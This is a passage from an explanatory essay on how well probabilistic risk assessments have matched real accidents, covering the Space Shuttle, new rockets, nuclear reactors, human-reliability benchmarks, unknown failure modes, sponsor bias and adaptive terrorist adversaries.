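SUBSAFE also depends on honest records, and auditors can check that a test certificate exists much more easily than they can check that it is true. In 2021, Elaine Thomas, a former metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, admitted falsifying strength tests on steel for Navy submarines over about three decades. The false results covered nearly half of the high-strength steel the foundry made for the Navy. No submarine is known to have failed because of it, perhaps because the designs had wide margins.

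SUBSAFE's evidence is still more direct than most evidence about software. An X-ray of a weld can reveal the crack that would let in water, but a record that programmers followed DO-178C doesn't show whether the code contains a particular fault.

### Why airliners are reliable anyway

Airliners have become extremely safe even though nobody could have confirmed their reliability before they flew. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer argues that manufacturers achieve this reliability by changing their designs slowly and learning from an enormous amount of service experience, rather than by testing and calculation. Airlines fly many similar aircraft, investigators study the crashes and near misses, and manufacturers correct what went wrong while keeping most of the design for the next model.

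The world's airliners fly about 60 million hours a year, so they accumulate a billion hours in less than 20 years, which no test programme could match. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar process in engineering generally. Designers replace the part that has caused the most trouble, use ordinary tests to show that the new part is better, and can then reasonably conclude that the whole system has improved.

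The 737 MAX is a difficult case for this explanation. It was a cautious update of an aircraft that had been in service since the 1960s, yet one new function, MCAS, made it dangerous. Downer's argument can explain this, because experience with earlier 737s provided little evidence about MCAS. But someone has to decide in advance whether a change is small enough for the old experience to apply, and manufacturers save money if the answer is yes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two software products are.

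If Downer is right, calculated probabilities deserve the least trust when a technology is new. The Boeing 787 was the first airliner to use large lithium-ion batteries for its main and backup power. Boeing had calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight-hours. In January 2013, this happened twice within two weeks, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. The NTSB later recommended that the FAA make sure manufacturers justify their assumptions and data when they use new technology, and the FAA cited that recommendation in its 2024 rule.

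Downer applies the same reasoning to nuclear reactors. There are only a few hundred of them, their designs vary, and the public will not accept a series of meltdowns as a way of learning. He therefore thinks regulators cannot know that reactors are as safe as their calculations indicate. A defender of PRA could reply that reactors need only meet a core damage limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, which is much easier to compare with experience than one in a billion per hour. That reply is weaker for large releases of radioactivity, because the limits are stricter and there is less experience to compare them with.

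Littlewood and Strigini conclude that regulators can refuse to allow new systems that depend on complex software, or allow them with only limited confidence that they meet the requirement. Regulators can also set a less strict requirement for the first years of service and tell the public that they are accepting more risk while experience accumulates.

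## How well have calculated risks matched the accidents that happened?

Accident records are usually a weak test of a calculated risk, because the systems that need a PRA rarely have many accidents. The Space Shuttle lost two crews in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 380 on every flight, there would still have been a 5% chance of two or more losses, and if it had been 1 in 22, a 5% chance of two or fewer. The record is therefore compatible, at 90% confidence, with any constant risk between those two figures, which differ by a factor of 17.

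Such a record can refute only a badly wrong estimate. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett collect several estimates that analysts made while the Shuttle was flying. The table adds the NASA managers' figure from before the Challenger accident and shows the probability of two or more losses under each estimate.

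| Estimate of losing a Shuttle | Who made it | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA managers before Challenger | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | J. H. Wiggins Company, 1982 (the higher of its two figures) | 0.8% |
| 1 in 234 | NASA, 1998 (unpublished) | 11% |
| 1 in 131 | NASA, 1995 | 28% |
| 1 in 35 | Sierra Energy and Risk Assessment, 1983 | 90% |

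The two losses rule out the managers' figure and count heavily against 1 in 1,000. They can't show which of the other three figures was closest, even though the highest is nearly seven times the lowest.

### The Shuttle's risk in hindsight

The Shuttle's risk changed over time because NASA kept modifying the vehicle. In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), Hamlin, an analyst at the Johnson Space Center, estimated the risk at important points in the programme. Hamlin started from NASA's latest PRA, which drew on 30 years of flights, and adjusted it to represent the Shuttle as it was on earlier flights. The model therefore included what NASA had learned from the two accidents about the booster joints and the foam.

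*First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) cites a Florida Today report that put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, and 1 in 90 at the end of the programme. Benjamin and colleagues reproduce a slightly lower figure, 1 in 12, for the first flight. By either figure, the early Shuttle was thousands of times more dangerous than NASA's managers had believed, and several times more dangerous than the 1 in 100 its engineers had suggested.

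These hindsight figures are also estimates, and the flight record is only a loose test of them. The risks in the newspaper report imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights, and NASA had one. If those risks were correct, the chance of one loss or none was about 1 in 4, so the figures may be right or too high.

The Shuttle's risk fell in steps, as NASA found and fixed problems, rather than gradually with each flight. It hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. Redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%. NASA later stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, as a federal directive required. More debris then began to hit the orbiter, and the risk rose by about 80%. The changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%.

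In 1983, after examining more of the data than the Wiggins study had, Sierra's analysts put the Shuttle's risk at 1 in 35, within a factor of four of the hindsight estimate. The Shuttle's programme manager, John Shannon, was therefore too generous when he said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time".

The PRAs of the 1990s were less accurate than Sierra's estimate, even though NASA had lost Challenger by then. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, point out that the PRAs' results were many times more favourable than the hindsight figures. They blame much of the optimism on the omission of human causes. They reviewed failures of rockets, spacecraft and other large systems, and found that mistakes in design, testing and checking mattered more than defective parts. Limited scope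 is another explanation. The 1995 PRA covered the engines and boosters but only three of the orbiter's systems, so its figure of 1 in 131 left out part of the risk.

NASA's later PRAs covered much more. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues put the risk per flight at 1 in 85, with a 90% range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59, and considered this highly consistent with the two losses in 129 flights. But analysts had built the model using what both accidents revealed, so the agreement isn't an independent test. The model also described the improved Shuttle of 2009, while the record included flights from the early 1980s, when the Shuttle was far more dangerous. If the hindsight study is right, the calculated risk and the loss rate should not have matched closely.

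### New rockets fail more often

Uncrewed rockets provide a better test because they have failed more often. Benjamin and colleagues counted the failures of 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Of the 75 launches that were among the first five of their kind, 21 failed (28%). About 7% of all 3,665 launches failed.

Some of that difference reflects the general progress of rocketry since the 1950s. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) excludes the earliest rockets by using American launches from 1980 to 2017. It counts the first two flights of each new or substantially modified rocket from developers that already had at least five successful launches. Of these 151 flights, 15 failed, or about 1 in 10.

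Both counts are well below the figure of about one failure in two first flights that John Honeycutt quoted before Artemis II. Cross and Vesely left out inexperienced developers, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Many of the rockets in their count were also new versions of old ones, such as the many Atlas and Delta models.

Cross and Vesely explain why a PRA usually gives a lower figure for a new rocket. Analysts typically model a mature vehicle, whose designers have already found and removed the faults that early flights reveal. Design errors, bad installation and poor quality control cause many early failures, but the model omits these causes or gives them too little weight. The risk of a rocket's first flight can be ten times the risk once it has matured.

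Cross and Vesely added up the early failure rates of each kind of part in a hypothetical rocket with three main engines, two solid boosters and two upper-stage engines, and got a total of 13%, or about 1 in 7. They estimate that the risk would fall to 1 in 14 after one success and 1 in 75 after ten. A developer can lower the initial risk by using parts that have already flown on other rockets. In their example, proven boosters and upper-stage engines reduce it to about 9%.

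They also propose a way to combine the two kinds of evidence:

*p* = (1 − *f*) × PRA estimate + *f* × early-flight estimate

The weight *f* is 1 for a completely unproven design and 0 for a mature one. If the PRA gives 1 in 100, early flights suggest 1 in 10, and analysts choose an *f* of 0.5, the combined risk is 5.5%, or about 1 in 18. The result depends heavily on *f*, which is a judgement about how much the developer has learned. But a reviewer can see and question that judgement, whereas a PRA of a mature vehicle implicitly sets *f* to zero.

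### A margin for what analysts missed

Benjamin and colleagues suggest a more general correction. They divide a system's risk into the part that analysts understand and the part that is "unknown or underappreciated", meaning that people have either not thought of it or underestimated it. The Shuttle's two fatal problems were underestimated. Engineers knew before Challenger that O-rings could fail in the cold, and before Columbia that foam could damage the orbiter.

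To measure the effect on the Shuttle, they took Hamlin's hindsight model and replaced its probabilities for booster failure and debris strikes with the much lower values that applied at the end of the programme. The adjusted model represents what a careful PRA might have found if neither accident had happened. The calculated risk of the first flight fell from 1 in 12 to about 1 in 42. The hindsight risk was about five times the adjusted figure just before Challenger's last flight, and about three times before the 87th flight.

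They estimated similar multipliers for uncrewed rockets from how often each type failed early on. The multiplier was about 10 for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya family, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure, and about 3 for the American Atlas. It was about 1 for Delta, because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that proved unreliable. On all the systems they examined, total risk halved after about 40 flights.

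NASA's outside safety advisers, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, had asked for a correction of this kind in their report for 2014. They warned that the actual risk of the new Moon rocket and the Orion capsule could be significantly higher than the calculated risk, especially on early flights. They wanted a "healthy margin" between the calculated risk and the limit, similar to the reserves engineers already keep for a spacecraft's mass, cost and schedule.

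Benjamin and colleagues propose setting the margin as a multiple of the calculated risk. The last column of the table applies their proposal to NASA's limit of 1 in 30 for losing the crew on an early Artemis landing.

| Kind of system | Margin, as a multiple of the calculated risk | Highest calculated risk that would meet a limit of 1 in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, with the risk no longer falling | 0 | 1 in 30 |
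| New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure, and safety ahead of cost | About 1 | 1 in 60 |
| New, with some of the problems in the next row | About 2 | 1 in 90 |
| New technology, significant time pressure, and cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 | 1 in 150 |
| The same, with extreme time pressure and safety well behind cost or schedule | Up to 9 | 1 in 300 |

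The margin is a better default than zero, which an organisation assumes when it compares a new system's PRA directly with a limit. But the evidence is thin, because each row rests largely on one rocket family, and the authors already knew how often the rockets had failed when they described how those programmes were managed. To apply the larger margins, an organisation would also have to admit that it put schedule ahead of safety.

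Another difficulty is that the margin for unknown risks shrinks in proportion to the calculated risk. The authors defend this by pointing out that a good repair often protects against more than the problem that prompted it. After the Columbia accident, for example, astronauts inspected the heat shield in orbit, where they could find damage from space debris as well as from foam. But the authors acknowledge that if a narrow repair reduces only the calculated risk, the margin should not shrink.

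### Counting damaged reactors

Commercial reactors have had three accidents that melted much of a core: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years, so Benjamin and colleagues put the rate at about 1 in 5,000 reactor-years. This is four times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 1 in 20,000. The total has since passed 20,000 reactor-years, according to International Atomic Energy Agency records, without another such accident.

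The rate also depends on whether one counts accidents or damaged reactors, because three reactors melted down at Fukushima.

| What is counted | Number | Rate over 20,000 reactor-years | Compared with 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 3 times as high |
| Damaged cores | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 5 times as high |

Five is the better number to compare with a PRA, because most PRAs calculate how often a single reactor suffers core damage. An earthquake that destroys three reactors should appear in the results for all three. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they provide little more evidence about the rate than one meltdown would. The uncertainty therefore depends on the number of accidents, which is three, and the 90% confidence interval runs from one accident in 2,600 reactor-years to one in 24,000.

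The Reactor Safety Study's estimate is just inside that range. If it had been right for every reactor in the world, the chance of three or more accidents by now would have been about 8%. The American regulator's later guideline of 1 in 10,000 fits the record better, because at that rate the chance would have been 32%.

Such a calculation tests PRA fairly only if it includes the right reactors. Rasmussen's team had studied two American plants and never claimed that its figure applied to Chernobyl, whose Soviet-designed reactors could become unstable at low power and had no full containment building. Engineers who object to pooling data from different reactors also point out that even the American reactors of the 1970s are a poor guide to today's, because owners improved control rooms and training after Three Mile Island.

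People who favour pooling reply that every accident looks exceptional afterwards. An analyst who excludes Chernobyl for its design, Three Mile Island for its control room and Fukushima for its sea wall will always be left with reactors that have a perfect record. The next accident may also happen at a plant with some unusual weakness. The critics are right that a world average is a poor guide to the risk at a particular modern plant, but it is a fair test of how well the industry as a whole has controlled the risk.

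Counting only American reactors, which the Reactor Safety Study was about, avoids choosing exclusions after the fact. They have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one core-damage accident. At the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident was about 22%, so this record doesn't refute the estimate. It doesn't confirm it either, because at a rate four times as high, 1 in 5,000, the expected number of accidents would be one.

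The timing of the accidents is some evidence that reactors have become safer. Two of the three happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years worldwide, and only one in the 16,000 or so since. But even if the accident rate had never changed, there would have been about a 10% chance of at least two of the three happening in the first fifth of the record.

Benjamin and colleagues defend the original estimate by excluding Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. They argue that the Reactor Safety Study did not model the poor control-room instruments behind Three Mile Island, and that the operators' actions at Chernobyl were outside the scope of any risk analysis of the time. Counting only Fukushima, which came from a known risk, gives one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, close to the prediction. But this is weak support, because a single accident in that time is compatible with a rate anywhere from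 1 in 3,200 to 1 in 290,000 reactor-years. It also wouldn't reassure people living near a reactor, because they are exposed to the omitted risks too.

### Learning from near misses

Regulators can get more evidence from accidents that almost happened. In 1979 the NRC began a programme to analyse these events, called *accident precursors*, after the Lewis group recommended paying more attention to them. For each event, analysts take what failed as given and use a PRA to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed.

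Suppose 1,000 of the cooling plants from the earlier calculation run for ten years. The PRA predicts that both pumps will fail together about once in those 10,000 plant-years, and that the operator will then fail to restore cooling 1 time in 10. If both pumps actually fail five times and the operators restore cooling each time, there are still no accidents. But each event carried a 10% chance of damage, so together they count as half an accident. That gives a damage frequency of 5 in 100,000 per year, almost five times the PRA's figure of 1.1 in 100,000. Although no plant was damaged, the owners have learned that they underestimated how often both pumps fail together.

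When the NRC's contractors applied this method to American reactors from 1969 to 1979, they estimated a core damage frequency between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 200 per reactor-year, far above the Reactor Safety Study's figure. The nuclear industry objected that the estimate was much too high. Three Mile Island alone accounts for much of the estimate, since one accident in the roughly 400 reactor-years up to then gives a frequency of 1 in 400.

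Later precursors suggest an improvement. The NRC calls an event "significant" if it carried at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of core damage, and it found none in the two decades after 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

Precursor studies can't replace a record of accidents, because they still rely on the PRA for the probability that the remaining safeguards fail. If the operators in the example actually failed half the time, the five events would count as 2.5 accidents instead of 0.5. But precursor studies do test the first part of each accident sequence against experience, and they can draw attention to a failure missing from the model.

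### When several teams analyse the same plant

Even when no accidents have happened, researchers can check whether different analysts calculate the same risk. If one team calculates a risk 100 times higher than another, at least one must be wrong by a factor of 10 or more. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the teams may rely on the same mistaken data.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, organised several benchmark exercises in the 1980s. In one, 15 teams from 11 countries estimated the chance of human error during a routine test and an operating disturbance at a nuclear plant. Their results differed widely, even between teams that used the same method. In another, 11 teams assessed the danger from an ammonia plant, and their results also differed widely.

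The centre and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory later coordinated a project called ASSURANCE, in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia store. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) summarises the project. *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* describes the site as having both refrigerated and pressurised tanks. The organisers compared the work stage by stage to see where the teams diverged. They found large differences in the teams' estimates of how often the same leak would happen and how far away the gas would cause harm.

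Those exercises compared analysts only with each other. The International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study also compared analysts' predictions with the performance of real operators. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* identifies this as the study's main difference from earlier work. Thirteen teams predicted how nuclear plant crews would perform in a full control-room simulator at Halden, Norway, and up to 14 crews then faced the same emergencies there. According to the NRC, the predictions covered nine actions after a steam generator tube rupture and four after a loss of feedwater.

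*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports that the predictions were too low in one scenario and too high in another, and that the results differed by a factor of nearly 1,000. At least one result must therefore have been wrong by a factor of about 30 or more. A 30-fold error in the operator's failure probability would change the cooling plant's frequency of damage from pump failures by the same factor.

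The quality of the prediction depended largely on the analysts' knowledge and experience, because the methods gave too little guidance on how to study a scenario. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) covers both the international study and a companion American study, which also compared teams that used the same method. This comparison helped the researchers separate the effect of the method from that of the person applying it.

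The simulator study included only 14 crews. If operators fail at a task 1 time in 10, there is still a 23% chance that all 14 crews succeed. The study could therefore show that a prediction for a difficult task was wrong, but it was too small to test the low error probabilities that PRAs use for easy tasks.

### Whether the rankings were better than the totals

Analysts who can't agree on a frequency may still agree on which accidents are most dangerous. In the ASSURANCE project, Lauridsen and colleagues found that the teams that used probabilities ranked accidents similarly, even though their frequency estimates differed widely. If one team assumes pipes break ten times as often as another team does, its estimates for all pipe accidents rise together and their order stays the same. However, teams that ranked accidents by consequences alone could reach completely different conclusions.

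Hamlin and colleagues compared their 2009 Shuttle PRA results with those from 2006 and found the same five scenarios ranked as the largest risks in both. Those five made up two-thirds of the total risk calculated in 2009. Launch debris had moved from first to third because NASA had reduced foam shedding and given crews ways to inspect and repair damage.

The order was much less stable lower down the list. Of the scenarios ranked sixth to tenth in 2009, all but one had ranked eighth or lower in 2006, and the other had not been on the earlier list. In that scenario, a crack spreads through a turbine wheel in one of the units that power the Shuttle's controls. It entered the top ten because analysts had found that the old probabilities lacked good evidence, not because the wheel had become more dangerous.

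A stable ranking can still be wrong if every version of the model shares the same mistake. In the reconstruction of what a PRA would have calculated without hindsight, a catastrophic booster failure has a probability of about 1 in 1,500 on the first flight, and a fatal debris strike about 1 in 940. Together they make up about 7% of the calculated risk, compared with almost three-quarters when the calculation uses hindsight. NASA's underestimate was therefore concentrated in the two problems that each killed a crew. Multiplying every probability by 3.5 would have corrected the total for the first flight but left both problems at the same rank.

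That reconstruction may be too harsh on the analysts of the time. The Wiggins study gave the boosters far too low a probability of failure, but it had already ranked them as the greatest danger, and that ranking was more useful than its overall risk estimate. Rasmussen's team had a similar success with reactors, drawing attention to small leaks and operator errors before the Three Mile Island accident.

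A risk assessment can also produce a total that looks right but rank the causes wrongly. Williams and colleagues tested their own method on the Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage. They calculated a 4.5% chance of failure, compared with an actual rate of 6.7%, and considered this reasonable agreement. But their scores for the underlying causes differed significantly from what had gone wrong. The agreement on the total is also weak evidence for the method, because a rate of 6.7% corresponds to one failure in 15 flights, which is compatible with a true risk anywhere from 0.3% to 28%.

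PRAs have been fairly reliable for identifying weaknesses worth examining, but not for deciding which ones are safe to ignore. Before the Columbia accident, for example, NASA had not properly tested its models of foam damage to the wing for the full range of flight conditions. Any probability based on those models would have ranked foam damage too low.

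## Can a risk number be trusted when some ways of failing are unknown?

*Completeness uncertainty* is uncertainty about the accident causes that analysts have left out of a PRA. The NRC's guidance divides these into causes that analysts know about, such as a fire they excluded to save time, and causes that nobody has thought of. Analysts can estimate the most that each known cause could add to the total risk, but they can't do this for the unknown ones.

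Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, point out that no test can show that a list of hazards is complete. They cite a study by Suokas and Pyy, who compared several chemical plants' hazard analyses with the accidents and incidents that occurred there over the following years. The analyses had significant gaps. They were best at identifying physical failures and worst at identifying design and management problems.

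An organisation can allow for unknown ways of failing by multiplying its calculated risk by a factor based on the errors measured in estimates for earlier systems, but only if the new system resembles the earlier ones. Critics therefore ask whether the number can be trusted at all.

### The analysis itself may be wrong

An analysis gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the analysis is sound. But any analysis may contain a mistake, and the disaster may then be far more likely than calculated. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, conclude that when the calculated probability is tiny, most of the risk may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. They express this with a standard formula:

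P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report calculates a risk of 1 in a billion. A reader gives the report a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that if it is, the chance of disaster is also 1 in 1,000. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. With the same two doubts, a calculated risk of 1 in 10,000 would rise by only about 1%. The correction therefore matters most for extremely small numbers, such as aviation's limit of one in a billion.

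The reader's two inputs are hard to know. To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues look at how often careful people make mistakes. One statistical model suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The rate of serious flaws is probably higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1–2% of the time they administer a drug. Neither biomedical research nor giving drugs is much like a PRA, so these figures are only a rough guide.

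A reviewer can do better by checking separately whether the theory, the model and the calculations are adequate. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, but his theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

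Longer analyses are more likely to contain calculation errors. A safety study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York, considered whether the collider might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. The study took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

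The chance of disaster if the analysis is flawed is even harder to estimate, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety case. The argument relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies, but people could only observe a world that had survived, however dangerous such collisions were. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original estimate.

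A defender of the original number can therefore object that the formula replaces one doubtful figure with two. Ord and colleagues reply that crude inputs are enough to show that the original is too low. Even if there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong and the report's 1 in a billion was right, the remaining 10% chance of a 1 in a million risk would raise the estimate to about 1 in 10 million. This is a good reason to raise the report's estimate, but it doesn't make 1 in a million reliable.

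Analysts can also reduce the chance of a flaw by finding independent arguments for the same conclusion. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano did this in 2008 when they examined the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, would create a dangerous black hole. They gave three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. The last was that any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

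If three arguments each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and their errors were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in a billion. But arguments can share a mistaken assumption, much as pumps can share contaminated oil. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke in a talk of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰, which is more confidence than three arguments could justify.

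### Accidents in which every part works

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that designers can't foresee and operators can't easily understand, which he called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people can't step in. Small faults in such a system, he argued, will eventually combine into an accident.

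Perrow doubted that more safeguards would solve the problem, because each one adds new interactions. In 1966, for example, a metal plate added for safety broke loose inside the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan, blocked the flow of coolant and caused some fuel to melt. Reorganising the staff may not help either, because complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires strict central procedures.

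The best reply to Perrow is that an inevitable accident can still be rare. An accident that happens once in 50 years and one that happens once in a million years are both inevitable if the system runs long enough. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power but keep chemical plants, and nobody can justify that choice without some view of how likely and how severe the accidents are. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers have found organisations, such as aircraft carriers, that run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents.

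Nancy Leveson objects that PRA models accidents as combinations of failures, so it can miss accidents in which every component does what its designers specified. One of her examples, cited by Rae and colleagues, is the Mars Polar Lander. In 1999, its software probably registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air.

Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. Suppose the cooling plant from the earlier calculation has an automatic controller that starts the emergency pumps when the water level falls. An operator can stop the pumps to avoid overfilling the vessel. The analysis has four steps:

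1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is damage to the plant, and the hazards are too little cooling and an overfilled vessel.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command and what information comes back. The operator and the controller both command the pumps, and both rely on the same water gauge.
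3. They examine how each command could be unsafe, as in the table below.
4. They look for reasons why each unsafe command might be given.

| How "stop the pumps" could be unsafe | Result in the cooling plant |
|---|---|
| The operator doesn't give the command when it is needed | The vessel overfills |
| The operator gives it when the plant still needs cooling | The plant overheats |
| The operator gives it too early or too late | The water is too low or too high when the pumps stop |
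| The command stays in force too long | The pumps stay off when the level falls again |

In the second row, the operator might stop the pumps because the gauge reads high. Steam bubbles can push water up past the gauge while the rest of the system is running dry, as happened at Three Mile Island. The gauge shows the level correctly, the pumps work as designed, and the operator follows training that warns against overfilling. An engineer who finds this scenario can add a temperature reading and prevent anyone from stopping the pumps while the plant is too hot.

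The earlier calculation did not include an operator who turns off working pumps. Apostolakis lists such harmful actions, which analysts call errors of commission, among the things PRA does not handle well.

But STPA does not estimate how likely its scenarios are, so it can't rank hazards by likelihood or show whether a plant meets a numerical limit. An owner who can afford only one change would not learn whether to fix the gauge or the causes of failure that the pumps share. Analysts also can't prove that their list of scenarios is complete, because they may have left someone out of the control structure or failed to imagine why a command would seem sensible. Leveson and John Thomas report in their *STPA Handbook* (2018) that STPA found more scenarios than older methods did in comparisons. That is encouraging, but a longer list doesn't by itself show that a plant will have fewer accidents.

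Engineers can use STPA to find a missing branch and PRA to calculate how much it matters. Suppose operators wrongly stop working pumps on 1 in 1,000 demands, and fail to correct the mistake 1 time in 10. With 0.1 demands a year, this adds 10 in a million per year to the plant's damage frequency, nearly doubling the earlier 10.8. Evidence for the 1 in 1,000 is hard to find, and it is even harder to put a number on managers gradually coming to tolerate poor maintenance. Apostolakis thinks PRA may never include the effect of an organisation's culture on how its crews behave.

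### Results that suit the sponsor

Analysts make many judgements in a PRA, such as which failures to include and which records apply. The organisation paying for the work often wants to show that the risk is below a limit. If several inputs are defensible, an analyst can choose the favourable ones without making an obvious mistake, and readers may then take the result for a measurement. A PRA that meets a limit may therefore reflect its sponsor's needs more than the system's actual risk. A committee's decision to assume a low failure rate for the Shuttle's boosters is an unusually open example.

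The pressure can also be subtle. Rae and colleagues warn that estimates tend to be "pulled" towards the acceptable side of a target, and they advise being suspicious of any result close to one. They quote the Lewis group's complaint that the Reactor Safety Study showed "a pervasive regulatory influence in the choice of uncertain parameters".

Rae and colleagues listed 78 flaws in risk assessments and sorted them into four levels. An assessment must be free of the flaws at one level before it can move up to the next.

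| Level | Condition of the assessment | Example of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody can tell how the analysts reached the result | The report doesn't say where the system's boundary is |
| 2 | The errors greatly outweigh the uncertainty under study | The result exactly meets an outside target |
| 3 | The errors are about as large as that uncertainty | Analysts treat linked failures as independent |
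| 4 | Competent experts can reasonably disagree | Experts dispute which data to use |

They compared the list with nine published peer reviews, including those of the Reactor Safety Study and of NASA's methods after Challenger. All but two of the flaws appeared in at least one review, and the authors had seen the other two themselves. This is good evidence that such mistakes happen, but nine reviews are too few to show how common each one is.

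They also reject the claim that PRA totals are accurate enough to compare with a limit, citing the European benchmark exercises on chemical plants, in which estimates commonly differed by a factor of more than 1,000 and sometimes by a million. They found no adequate test of the weaker claim that PRA improves safety more than similar methods without numbers. They believe PRA done well probably helps people design safer systems, but say they can't show it.

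Even an honest estimate can mislead if people drop its conditions. An analyst may report a risk of 1 in 100 million per year "if the estimated failure rates hold and the model is correct", and the audience may remember only the 1 in 100 million. Decision-makers may also not want to hear the conditions. *Weaknesses and Failures*, a 2011 set of slides on risk assessment, warns that wider ranges of uncertainty often lead to results that decision-makers and vested interests do not welcome.

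A defender of PRA can reply that adjectives are even easier to adjust than numbers, and harder to check. The most extreme estimate that Rae and colleagues had seen was a 1-in-10⁷² chance that a mechanical containment system would fail when needed. The analysts had assumed that twelve restraining bolts would fail independently, which would give that result if each bolt had a 1-in-a-million chance of failing. If one bolt failure in 1,000 had a cause that affected all twelve, the answer would be about 1 in a billion, or 10⁶³ times as high. Reviewers found the mistake because the number was absurd. If the report had described the risk as "extremely remote", they might have missed it.

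This reply works only if someone competent and independent checks the analysis. Rae and colleagues accept that many of the same flaws affect assessments without numbers, and they don't propose abandoning PRA. But they found little evidence on how well expert review detects errors.

### An adversary who adapts

A terrorist may choose a target because the defender thinks it is safe, so the chance of each attack depends on what the attacker knows and on how the defender responds to the analysis. Mechanical failures are different, because a pump does not become more likely to fail when an analyst calls it reliable. If the defender treats the chance of an attack as fixed, the analysis can lead the defender to protect the wrong place.

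The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) faced this problem with a bioterrorism risk assessment it completed in 2006 to guide the country's defences. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical and statistical mistakes, needlessly complicated models and more detail than the data could support. It also questioned how DHS had modelled the behaviour of terrorists. DHS, which had commissioned the review, promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to incorporate the criticisms it found credible.

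Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended PRA in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They multiplied the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the damage it would do, and called the result a useful first indicator of risk. They argued that all probabilities, whether about terrorists or machines, depend on what the analyst knows.

Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that the attacker's knowledge matters more than the defender's. In one of their examples, an attacker chooses between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. Without a defence, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both.

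A simple PRA predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, in which case the attacker tries A instead. The table shows the expected deaths.

| Defence | Attacker can't investigate | Attacker can find out whether B will work |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on A | 600,000 | 612,000 |
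| Concentrate on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Protect against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

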